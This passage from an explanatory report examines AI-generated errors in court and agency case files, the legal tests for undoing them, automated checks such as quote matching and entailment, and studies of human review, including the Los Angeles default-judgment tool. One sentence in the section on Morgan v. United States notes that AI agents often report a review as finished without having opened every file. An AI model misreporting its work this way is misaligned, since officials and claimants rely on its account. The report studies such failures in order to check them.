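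AI errors were only part of the reason for cancelling the injunction. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the opinion at length, including Smith's criticism that Wingate accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. The new judge must follow the Supreme Court's method for challenges to a whole law, which involves examining the full range of situations the law covers. The injunction might well have failed on these grounds even if nobody had used Perplexity.

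The errors mattered more to the choice of a new judge. Smith objected that Wingate had "merely excised" the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. This seems right as a general point about corrections. If a judge grants an order partly because three universities have cancelled programmes, deleting that claim leaves a gap in the reasoning, and the judge has to ask again whether the remaining evidence is enough. Smith also thought Wingate, after so much embarrassment, might be tempted to prove his first view correct. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the panel's concern that an objective observer "might question the impartiality of the proceedings".

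The appeal judges could compare the two versions of the restraining order only because the state had attached the original to a later motion, and they called themselves "grateful" and "lucky" to have it. A court that replaces a faulty AI-assisted document should keep the old version, because without it nobody can work out what the error affected.

After the ruling, the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and one of their lawyers said the law would take effect seven days after that deadline or after a refusal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

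A similar failure came to light in New Jersey on 23 July 2025, the day of Wingate's correction, when Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations. An intern had used AI, and Neals hadn't noticed the errors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). Neals has since banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

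### When an error makes a decision unlawful

Whether a factual mistake legally invalidates a decision depends on what kind of mistake it was and whether it mattered. That depends partly on whether the AI left something out, got it wrong or made it up.

An official who reads only a summary that leaves out important evidence may breach the duty to consider the relevant evidence. English law also imposes a duty to make reasonable inquiries, known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. In a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, barristers argue that the Home Office has a heightened form of this duty towards its AI tools and must properly investigate how accurate they are and how they affect the quality of decisions. The barristers also see a significant risk that caseworkers who rely on summaries will overlook relevant evidence or base refusals on "material errors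 of fact", according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. Their opinion is not a court ruling, but the duties it relies on are well established.

A misreading is more likely to count as an error of fact. The leading English case is *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), in which the Court of Appeal set four conditions for overturning a decision because of such an error. There must have been a mistake about an existing fact, including whether evidence on a point was available. The true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The person challenging the decision, or their advisers, must not have caused the mistake. The mistake must also have played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning.

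Suppose an asylum applicant said in her interview that police arrested her in March, but the AI summary gives the date as May, and the Home Office refuses her claim because May conflicts with the March date in her written statement. The Home Office is mistaken about what she said in the interview, which she can prove even though she can't easily prove when the arrest took place. If the refusal letter mentions the two dates, she has a good chance of meeting all four conditions. If it describes her account only as "inconsistent in several respects", she may struggle to discover the mistake or to show that it played a material part in the decision.

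Fabrications are usually the easiest errors to challenge, because a court can set aside a finding that has no evidence behind it. US courts can also overturn an agency's decision if its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had. Both arguments depend on the fabrication appearing in the written reasons, so an invented detail that only made the official more suspicious is much harder to challenge.

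#### Can someone else do the reading?

The Supreme Court considered the human version of this question in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms alleged that he had not heard or read any of the evidence and had relied only on consultations with his staff. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Court held that, if the allegation was true, the firms had not received the full hearing that the law required.

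Hughes meant that the person who made the decision had to consider and weigh the evidence that justified it. The Secretary did not have to sit through every hearing or do all the reading alone. An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it.

On this reasoning, an AI summary isn't unlawful just because the official didn't write it, since the tool does work that the Court allowed staff to do. But the tool may not count as "competent", and the official may be less able to question its work. A judge who doubts a clerk's memo can ask what the clerk read, what seemed unimportant and why. An LLM will answer the same questions, but its answer may not be a true account of how it produced the summary, and agents often report that a review is finished when they haven't opened every file. An official who reads the key documents as well as the summary is probably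 safe under *Morgan*, but one who reads only the summary has considered only the evidence it contains.

The principle is also hard to enforce. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the Secretary had admitted reading only parts of the record, though he had read the firms' briefs and discussed proposed findings with officials. The Court set the rates aside because the firms had had no fair chance to see and answer the government's case, not because he had read too little of the record. In 1941, it ruled that courts should not probe an official's thought process. A claimant who suspects that an official read only an AI summary will therefore usually need other evidence, such as a log showing which documents the official opened.

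### Why early errors are hard to undo

Appeal courts generally leave findings of fact alone because the judge who heard the witnesses can usually assess them better, and a second full trial would be expensive. In US federal courts, an appeal court can overturn a trial judge's finding only if it is "clearly erroneous". In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court explained that a finding must stand if it is plausible in light of the whole record, even if the appeal judges would have decided differently. The rule also covers findings based on documents, although appeal judges can read a document as well as the trial judge can.

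*Anderson* also covers findings that a judge didn't write. The trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyers to draft findings, and the losing side objected. The Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but held that the findings are still the court's own and can be overturned only if they are clearly wrong. By the same logic, a finding that began as a sentence in an AI summary could receive the deference due to a judge who had weighed the evidence.

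Other US rules protect agencies' findings even more strongly. A court must accept the Social Security Administration's findings if "substantial evidence" supports them, which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. In asylum cases, a court must accept findings of fact unless any reasonable decision-maker would have had to conclude the opposite. A plausible misreading can easily survive these tests because other evidence often supports the same finding. The person appealing may also have to show that the error did harm. The Supreme Court applied that requirement to veterans' benefits in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009).

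Omissions are especially hard to challenge in England. In *Volpi v Volpi* (2022), the Court of Appeal repeated that it must assume, unless there is a compelling reason not to, that a trial judge considered all the evidence, including documents the ruling doesn't mention. Suppose Ms Orme loses because the summary left out the landlord's letter, and the ruling doesn't mention it. The appeal court starts by assuming that the judge read the letter and found it unhelpful. Her appeal is easier to argue if the judge wrote that Tarn had sent the notice to her current address, because the letter is evidence against that finding, than if the judge wrote only that Tarn had given proper notice.

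An early finding can also affect later cases. When someone brings a new claim in a British immigration tribunal, the judge starts from the previous judge's findings, under a 2002 ruling called *Devaseelan*. New evidence can displace them, but the applicant has to produce it. If the first judge disbelieved her because of a date that software got wrong, she may have to explain that date again years later, perhaps without knowing where it came from.

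Some systems decide appeals afresh. A judge who hears a Social Security appeal looks at the whole claim again and owes no deference to the state office that refused it. The same is generally true of the Board of Veterans' Appeals. This can correct early errors, but only for people who appeal, and many won't know they have a reason to. The second decision-maker also needs to go back to the original documents. If staff prepare the appeal from the facts the tool extracted the first time, the new judge may repeat the old mistake without realizing it.

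## Automatic checks before a person looks

An error is easier to correct before a decision than on appeal, so developers run automatic checks on the extracted facts before a person reads them. These checks take so little computing that they can run on every entry in every file. Most can't detect mistakes made in scanning, transcription or translation.

### Quote matching

In quote matching, the tool has to return each fact with the exact words it came from. A program that uses no AI then searches the file for those words. If it finds them, it records their position, which also provides the source link. If it doesn't, it flags or rejects the entry. If the tool made up an interest rate of 19.9% for the Orme loan, it would also have to make up a quotation, and the search would not find it.

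The developer has to decide how closely a quotation must match the source. Text from a PDF often contains stray spaces and line breaks, and LLMs tend to clean these up when copying, so a search for identical characters rejects many good quotations. A looser search accepts small differences, but some of those matter. Changing 3 March to 13 March adds only one character. Dropping "not" from Ms Orme's sentence about the default notice removes four characters out of 67, so the two versions are still about 94% the same.

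*What Are the Facts?* (Bendová, Knap and colleagues, 2025) describes a good way to keep a model's changes to the court's wording out of the extracted text. The program extracts the passage in Slovak criminal verdicts that describes what the offender did. It first looks for the standard phrases before and after this passage, such as "is found guilty that", and allows for the Slovak habit of s p a c i n g out letters to mark a new part of the verdict. If that fails, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 reads the verdict, with a long prompt that defines the passage and gives examples. Another program then finds the stretch of the verdict most similar to the model's answer and stores that instead of the answer. The stored text is therefore always the court's own, including any "not" that the model dropped. If no stretch is similar enough, the program stores nothing.

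The replacement step made a large difference. Of 100 model answers that the researchers compared with the verdicts, 26 were identical to the source, 71 were 95% to 99% the same, and the lowest was between 80% and 89%. A strict search would have rejected the 74 that were not identical.

The researchers tested each method on 400 verdicts in which law students had marked the correct passage.

| Method | Found a passage | At least 95% the same as the students' passage |
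|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Flexible phrases | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 98.75% | 91.75% |
| Flexible phrases, then Gemini where they failed | 99.5% | 92.0% |

Gemini returned nothing for five verdicts, either because the text was too long or because Google's safety filter blocked it, probably because of subjects such as drugs. Criminal and asylum files are full of such subjects, so a court should check that its tool doesn't skip documents because of them. On 200 verdicts chosen for their difficulty, Gemini closely matched the students in 84%. It found no passage in 12%, mostly because the wording didn't fit the rules in the prompt, but these empty results are at least visible.

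In many of the imperfect matches, the model copied too much or stopped too early. Quote matching can't detect this, because the copied words still appear in the source. In the Orme file, the defence states that Ms Orme "denies that she agreed to any fee", so the quotation "she agreed to any fee" would pass. Requiring whole sentences would prevent that error, but the tool could still put a real sentence in the wrong field or quote the £3,250 balance that Tarn later corrected. Facts are also easier to extract from verdicts than from case files, because verdicts are short and give one official version of events.

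### Filters for references, dates and names

Some facts have a standard form, so a program can check them even when the wording differs. A date filter, for example, lists every date in the source and in the AI's output, converts both lists to one format so that "13/3/24" matches "13 March 2024", and removes from the output any date that the source doesn't contain.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, measured how well such a filter works for legal references. They used DeepSeek V3, a cheap LLM, to divide 328,605 Italian tax judgments into the legal issues that each court decided. For each issue, the model listed the relevant facts and references and summarised the reasoning and outcome. The filter then tested every reference in up to three ways:

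1. It looks for the same text in the judgment, ignoring spaces and punctuation.
2. If that fails, a program called Linkoln converts the reference, and all those in the judgment, into standard identifiers and compares them.
3. If that also fails, the filter looks for the number of the law or case, with the right year within 100 characters of it.

A reference stays if it passes any of these tests. General principles, such as legal certainty, have no number, so they must appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles that two tax-law experts drew up.

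The experts checked the model's 264 references from 50 judgments and counted 31 as fabricated. The filter removed 29 of those, reducing the share of fabricated references from 11.7% to 0.9%. The two it missed had a number and year that appeared in the judgment but named the wrong court. Twenty of the 31 were supposed legal principles, and 12 of those were phrases that appeared in the judgment but weren't legal principles, so they were closer to misreadings. The filter also deleted seven valid references. In a case file, it would be better to flag suspect items than to delete them, since each wrong deletion creates an omission.

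The filter checks only that a reference appears somewhere in the judgment. Each expert considered only about 73% of the filtered references relevant to the issue the model had attached them to. A date filter would have the same weakness. It would accept 13 March as the date of the Orme loan, because the file gives that date for the telephone call.

Piccioli and colleagues also found that the model left out issues. It extracted an average of 1.56 per judgment, while the two experts found 2.09 and 1.77. Of the model's 78 issues, 74 were in the judgments, but it found only 70% of one expert's issues and 82% of the other's. This was partly because the prompt called for the main issues, "typically one or two".

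A program can also list items in the source that the output doesn't mention. On 31 of the judgments, Linkoln alone, applied to the section with the judge's reasons, found 96% of the references one expert considered relevant and 88% of those the other did. The LLM and filter together found 77% and 78%, but with fewer irrelevant references. If a program listed every date in the Orme file and crossed out those in the output, 28 April 2024 would remain and lead the reader to the landlord's letter. In a 600-page file, thousands of dates might remain, so listing the documents from which the output took no date, name or sum might work better.

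In the Mississippi case, a filter that compared the names in the draft order with the court's list of parties would have exposed the 11 false plaintiffs. But summaries and accounts of a judge's reasoning have no standard form, so, as Piccioli and colleagues note, a developer would need another LLM to check them, and that LLM might make mistakes too.

### Entailment checks and source links

A passage *entails* a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is. In an entailment check, a second model compares a statement with a passage and labels it as supported, contradicted or neither. It should label the entry "Ms Orme received a default notice" as contradicted by Ms Orme's sentence about the notice. This check can catch lost negations, swapped names and invented details in text that the tool wrote in its own words. It is far less useful for catching omissions, as the experiment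 on medical notes showed.

The result depends on which passage the checker receives. Without the heading of the claim form, sentence 2 of the Orme file supports the entry "Ms Orme agreed to a £250 fee". The checker therefore needs each document's author and purpose as well as its text. A checker that receives only one passage will wrongly flag the total repaid, because neither the claim form nor Tarn's letter alone supports £1,400. A checker that receives only Exhibit A will confirm the wrong balance every time.

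If the tool writes its summary first, software then has to find a source for each sentence. *Where did you get that?* (Violet B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. One used an entailment model to find the source sentence that best supported the summary sentence, and the other searched for the source sentence with the most similar meaning. Analysts who judged the results for 30 summary sentences found the similarity search better. They also found more support when the software offered three possible source sentences instead of one along with the sentences around it.

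However, a passage can be similar in meaning to a claim without supporting it. "Ms Orme received a default notice" is very similar to the sentence in which she denies it, so a similarity search could easily link the two. An entailment check on the linked passage would catch the error.

The researchers then had a program pick out the most important sentences from the source and GPT-3.5 rewrite them as a paragraph. Analysts found full support for at least 74% of the sentences in these summaries on two collections of documents and 58.9% on a third, better than for summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote directly. The comparison somewhat favored this method, because on one collection the software had only about five extracted sentences from which to choose three. The experiments date from 2023, so the percentages mean little for current tools. The method still makes sense for courts, because the software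 tracks the source of each sentence from the start. But a sentence the program doesn't pick can't reach the summary.

### Agreement between models

A developer can also have two models extract the same facts, or run one model twice, and send any differences to a person. This works well if the models make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each model gets 10% of fields wrong and each field has three plausible wrong answers. If the errors are independent, both models give the same wrong answer in about 0.3% of fields (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3), and the comparison reveals nearly every error. But if one model is wrong 60% of the time when the other is, and their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, they share a wrong answer in 3.6% of fields (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the comparison misses more than a third of each model's errors.

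The second 60% in that example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own. An entailment checker could make the same mistake, though it can compare the extracted fact with the passage.

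The overlap can be even greater on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Both studies tested what models know without giving them documents. Models given the right page may share fewer errors.

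Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, came closer to the task of reading a file. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 48 fields from eight papers on knee surgery, 384 fields in all. Both were fully right in 315 fields, both partly right in 28 and both wrong in 15. (The paper also reports that at least one model was fully right in 365 fields, but its own breakdown adds up to 339.)

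GPT-5.2 had 56 fields that were wrong or incomplete. A person who checked only the fields where the two models' answers differ would find some of them, but the number can only be given as a range because the study's count of matching answers leaves out the 15 fields that both models got wrong. If the models gave the same wrong answer in all 15, the person would check 27 fields and find 14 of the 56 flaws. If they gave different answers in all 15, the person would check 42 fields and find 29. Checking about a tenth of the fields or fewer would therefore find between a quarter and about half of the flaws. This is efficient, but it misses too many flaws for matching answers to be treated as correct.

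Agreement between models is some evidence that an extracted fact is correct. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were 94% accurate where they agreed, while single models typically reach about 80%. Part of the difference is probably because models agree more often on easy fields.

Repeating a run with the same model may be more useful for finding omissions. Piccioli and colleagues ran their extraction twice on the 50 judgments, with settings that should have made the output repeatable. The first run found 78 issues and the second 83, but only 63 were in both, for a combined total of 98. The two runs agreed with each other less than the two experts did (an F1 on issues of 78.3%, compared with 88.1%). The experts hadn't checked the second run against their own lists, so some of the additional issues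 may be wrong, but a person could reject those.

### Confidence thresholds

Software can give each entry a confidence score. The score might be based on the probability the model assigned to the entry's words, or on how many repeated runs gave the same answer. The software accepts entries that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The share it accepts is called its coverage. Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage and the error rate among accepted entries. In this invented example, a tool produces 1,000 entries, 60 of them wrong.

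| Threshold | Accepted automatically | Errors among them | Error rate | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 36 | 4% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 700 | 14 | 2% | 300 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 600 |

At two minutes per entry, checking at the lowest threshold takes just over three hours and finds up to 24 errors. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 adds another ten hours of checking and finds at most ten more errors.

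These figures hold only if wrong entries tend to have low scores. If 20 of the model's 60 errors have scores above 99%, even the strictest threshold lets through at least 20 errors among 400 entries, an error rate of at least 5%. That is hardly better than accepting everything. The old Orme balance could easily be a high-scoring error, because Exhibit A states it clearly.

Sending doubtful entries to a second model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more computation, and combining the two kinds of grader brought only small gains.

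An agency can reduce the risk by setting the threshold according to how the fact will be used. In a loan dispute, it could send every entry about the default notice to a person, regardless of its score, and accept the date of a minor payment automatically. It could also send every empty field to a person, since a fact the tool never extracted has no score.

### Checking against outside records

Sometimes the software has to look outside the file, for example to confirm that an earlier ruling exists and was about what a party claims. Researchers have measured this best for citations in lawyers' briefs. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used LLMs, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 LLM-written statements of what real cases had decided, most of them wrong.

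They tested several AI agents on 390 of these excerpts. Each agent could look up citations in CourtListener (a free database of US rulings), open a ruling and search its text, or search the web. It had up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table gives the catch rates for two of the agents.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
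| The quotation has a word or two changed | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The brief misdescribes the ruling | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Without search, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. Even with search, about 59% of the passages it flagged were false alarms, compared with 24% for Claude Code. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. The perfect score on non-existent cases also calls for some caution, because the researchers created those citations with made-up names of law reports, which are easier to spot than a plausible invention. But GPT-5 also found more than ten real mistakes that the lawyers had made in the original briefs.

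Much of the trouble with page numbers comes from a lack of access. For many rulings, only the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis provide page numbers. About a fifth of the rulings that the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an article on the benchmark, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson add that Canada's free database, CanLII, doesn't allow automated access.

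Gaps in a database also cause false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 in other ways, such as finding another ruling that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided. Newer models would probably handle such gaps better, but no model can confirm a page number without opening a document that shows it.

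A missing item is easier to interpret when the checker searches the case file, because the file should contain everything the decision may rest on. If a quotation isn't there, it was probably fabricated or the page was badly scanned, whereas a ruling that isn't in CourtListener may be recorded somewhere else. A checker that uses outside records should therefore report "not found" separately from "wrong" and leave the items it can't find to a person.

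### Which errors each check can catch

Running several checks together helps most against fabrications. Misreadings are harder to catch because the tool can quote a passage correctly and still misread it. Omissions are the hardest to catch because there is no quotation to check for a fact the tool left out.

| Check | Omission | Misreading | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote matching | No | Changed words, but not a genuine quotation in the wrong field | Yes, if every entry needs a quotation |
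| Filter for references, dates and names | Only if it also lists items missing from the output | Only values that appear nowhere in the file | Most, for items with a standard form |
| Entailment check | No | Many, if the passage includes enough context | Many |
| Comparing two models or runs | Facts that only one of them found | Errors they don't share | Errors they don't share |
| Confidence threshold | Only fields left empty | Entries with low scores | Entries with low scores |
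| Search of outside records | No | Some, if the full text is available | Most, if the database is complete |

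## How people check the output, and why they miss errors

Automatic checks miss many errors, and how many of these people catch depends on what they look at, in what order and for how long. Courts often require careful human review without knowing how well it works. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed the rules and guidance on AI in New York's court system and found no body of evidence on how often people catch AI errors in legal work.

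### Five ways to check

A reviewer can read the case file before the AI's output. In the Orme file, this gives them a chance to notice the landlord's letter before seeing a list that leaves it out. The order matters because early information is hard to disregard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges were prone to anchoring (staying too close to the first figure they see) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what they already believe). Those experiments didn't involve AI summaries, but a summary that opens with "Ms Orme agreed to a £250 fee" could easily have the same effect. The drawback of reading the file first is that it takes as long as it would without AI, though the output may still include something the reviewer overlooked.

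Checking each entry against its source link is much quicker. The reviewer opens the linked passage and compares it with the entry, which should expose a dropped "not" or a date from the wrong sentence. This check won't reveal missing facts, though, and it can confirm outdated ones such as the £3,250 balance.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and a second reader can catch some of them. The two read the file independently, and a third person settles their differences. If each misses 30% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of the errors will be missed by both (0.3 × 0.3). That share will be higher if both start from the same AI-generated list.

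In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to establish the right answers for 188 debt cases. Law students read each case against detailed guidelines. Their first two sets of answers agreed in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the question, and the researchers added a third set and took the majority. High agreement can be misleading. On one question about the size of the debt, the readers agreed in 92% of cases, but κ was only 0.50 because nearly every case passes that test, so two careless readers who always ticked "satisfied" would agree almost as often. The method is also slow. Each reader took about 14 minutes per case, so three readers took about 42 minutes, while the court's own staff spend about four.

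Checking only the entries that software has flagged takes less work than checking them all. The share of errors caught is then the share that the software flags multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer recognises. In the knee-surgery study, the fields on which two models disagreed contained between a quarter and about half of one model's errors. A reviewer who recognised 90% of those would catch between 23% and 47% of that model's errors.

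The last chance to catch an error is at sign-off, when the decision-maker reads the finished summary or draft. A judge may notice a party who isn't in the case, but a plausible wrong date gives no reason to look further. Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, gave criminal justice students either an excerpt from a real ruling or an AI summary of it. Those who had only the summary couldn't answer questions about the case fully or correctly, and a judge who signs after reading only a summary has the same problem.

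Written policies don't guarantee that anyone makes these checks. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed invented material anyway. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much checking the tool and the task needed. That may be right, but the lawyer might have ignored a more detailed policy too.

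A check can also miss errors because it is designed to catch a different kind. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes a Judge Rodriguez who uses AI to prepare chronologies from court documents. His staff must get his approval for new tools, run AI work through Microsoft Word's editing features, and check AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis. Like the printing rule in Judge Wingate's court, these steps should expose an invented precedent but probably not a wrong date in a chronology.

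### The errors that remain

Suppose a tool gets a share e of the facts wrong, and a reviewer finds and corrects a share d of those errors. The share of facts still wrong after the review is

e(1 − d)

If 2% of extracted facts are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, 0.6% of the facts are still wrong after review. If errors are independent, about 14% of files with 25 facts contain at least one error after review (1 − 0.994²⁵).

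| Catch rate | Facts still wrong | Files with any error in 25 facts | Files with an error in 5 material facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 2.0% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 22% | 5% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |

Some reviewers catch far fewer than 70% of errors. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third. If reviewers caught 30% of errors, about 30% of these files would still contain one.

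The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct entry. If they wrongly change a share f of the correct facts, the share of wrong facts becomes

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Even a small f (the share of correct entries that a reviewer makes wrong) adds many errors, because this tool produces 49 correct facts for every wrong one. If a reviewer catches 70% of the errors but also spoils 1% of the correct entries, reading everything a second time lowers the share of wrong facts only from 2% to about 1.6%, and 33% of files still contain an error.

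A single catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of error a reviewer tends to miss. Suppose half of the tool's errors are misreadings, of which the reviewer catches 90%, and half are omissions, of which the reviewer catches 10%. The overall catch rate is 50%, so 22% of files still have an error after review. An agency that had tested its reviewers only on misreadings would expect errors to remain in 5% of files.

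An agency can measure d by planting known errors in AI output that people have already corrected, then giving it to reviewers who don't know which entries are wrong. If they find 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of d is 0.7, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83. If they find 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 0.64 to 0.76.

The same method can estimate how many real errors nobody has found. Suppose the agency plants its 50 errors in a fresh batch of output, and the reviewers find 35 of them, or 70%, along with 14 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the batch contained about 20 real errors (14 ÷ 0.7), and about six remain. The agency has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the files.

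The result depends on which errors the agency plants. An interest rate of 199%, for example, is too easy to spot. A fair test would include quotations in the wrong field, superseded figures and deleted facts, in roughly the proportions the tool produces them. Reviewers should also work at their normal pace, since people who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs to test AI agents, and courts could test their own staff in much the same way.

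### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles study provides the best evidence so far on how people check an AI tool that reads case files. It concerns default judgments, which courts give when a defendant never responds. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, only 6% of defendants respond. In the rest, nobody tells the court that the debt is too old or the sum is wrong, so the court has to find such defects itself.

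The study covers claims by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and then sue the borrowers. California law requires debt buyers to support their claims with particular documents. The court's staff receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, and they check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements in an average of four minutes.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, that should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, the debt buyer should have had to amend its papers first. The researchers estimate that Los Angeles may issue more than a thousand wrong judgments of this kind a year. The 4% figure is based on only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be quite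 a bit higher or lower.

#### The tool and the test

The researchers worked with judges and court attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant. It converts the case papers, about 55 pages on average, into text. For each question, it searches for the four or ten most relevant pages. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, then copies out the relevant quotations and tables, and a quote-matching program discards any that aren't in the file. The model uses the rest to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a short explanation. A reviewer can click through to the original PDF page, usually with the quotation highlighted.

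Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier experiments on AI advice had found that free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence they could check made them less likely to accept it.

The researchers tested the tool on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training that a court attorney helped design. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each, and decided whether the papers met seven requirements. The analysis covers 204 case reviews in each group. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

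| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the last payment date, and a claim within four years of it | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Evidence of the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Evidence of the debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Evidence of every later owner of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
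| A document showing that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| A sworn declaration from someone who knows the records | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| A request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Students with the tool were right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for those without it. They also spent about 13 seconds (26%) less on each requirement, or roughly a minute and a half less per case. The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for a fact. It saved little time on the agreement to the debt, which is usually in one place, or on the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning.

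#### Were the students checking, or just agreeing?

The tool alone was right on 92.7% of requirements, and students using it were right on 93.7%. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. The tool was wrong on 7.3% of requirements, so catching more than half of those errors should have left fewer than 3.7% wrong. But the students were wrong on 6.3%, so they must have overruled the tool when it was right on at least 2.6% of requirements, which is the f in the formula. These new errors offset much of the benefit of catching the tool's mistakes.

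Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed defect and a false alarm, although a missed defect is far worse for an absent defendant.

| Type of defect | Found by students alone | Found with the tool | Good cases wrongly rejected, alone | Good cases wrongly rejected, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 7% | 9% |
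| Needs an amendment | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 31% | 18% |

The tool helped students a lot in finding excessive amounts. For the other two types of defect, it mainly stopped them from rejecting good cases and helped them find only one more defect of each type. With numbers this small, one or two cases can change these results.

Students with the tool showed some signs of over-relying on it. For most requirements, they followed a wrong recommendation in a few cases that students without the tool decided correctly. The gains from following good recommendations outweighed these losses.

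The court might benefit more than the students did. The researchers picked 92 cases from requests for default judgment. The court had rejected none of them, although the audit found serious defects in six. Even the students without AI were stricter than the court, perhaps because they had a checklist and more time, so part of the improvement over the court's record may not require AI. However, the students were new to this work, and four hours is too short to show whether people stop opening the links after a few months. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

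They also replaced defendants' names with others that suggest a different race or gender, and the tool's accuracy hardly changed. They didn't test addresses or spending patterns, which might matter more.

A reviewer still has to decide whether each quotation proves what the law requires, and a judge has to grant or refuse the judgment. The reviewer also has to look beyond the pages the tool selected, because a reviewer who opens only those pages won't notice when the search has missed a relevant one. The researchers rarely saw such misses in their development cases.

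### Lawyers who verify facts

The Los Angeles students only had to compare statements with a file, but lawyers who work on company sales and share listings have to find out whether statements are true. For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 such lawyers for 45 to 60 minutes each about how they do this and where AI fits in.

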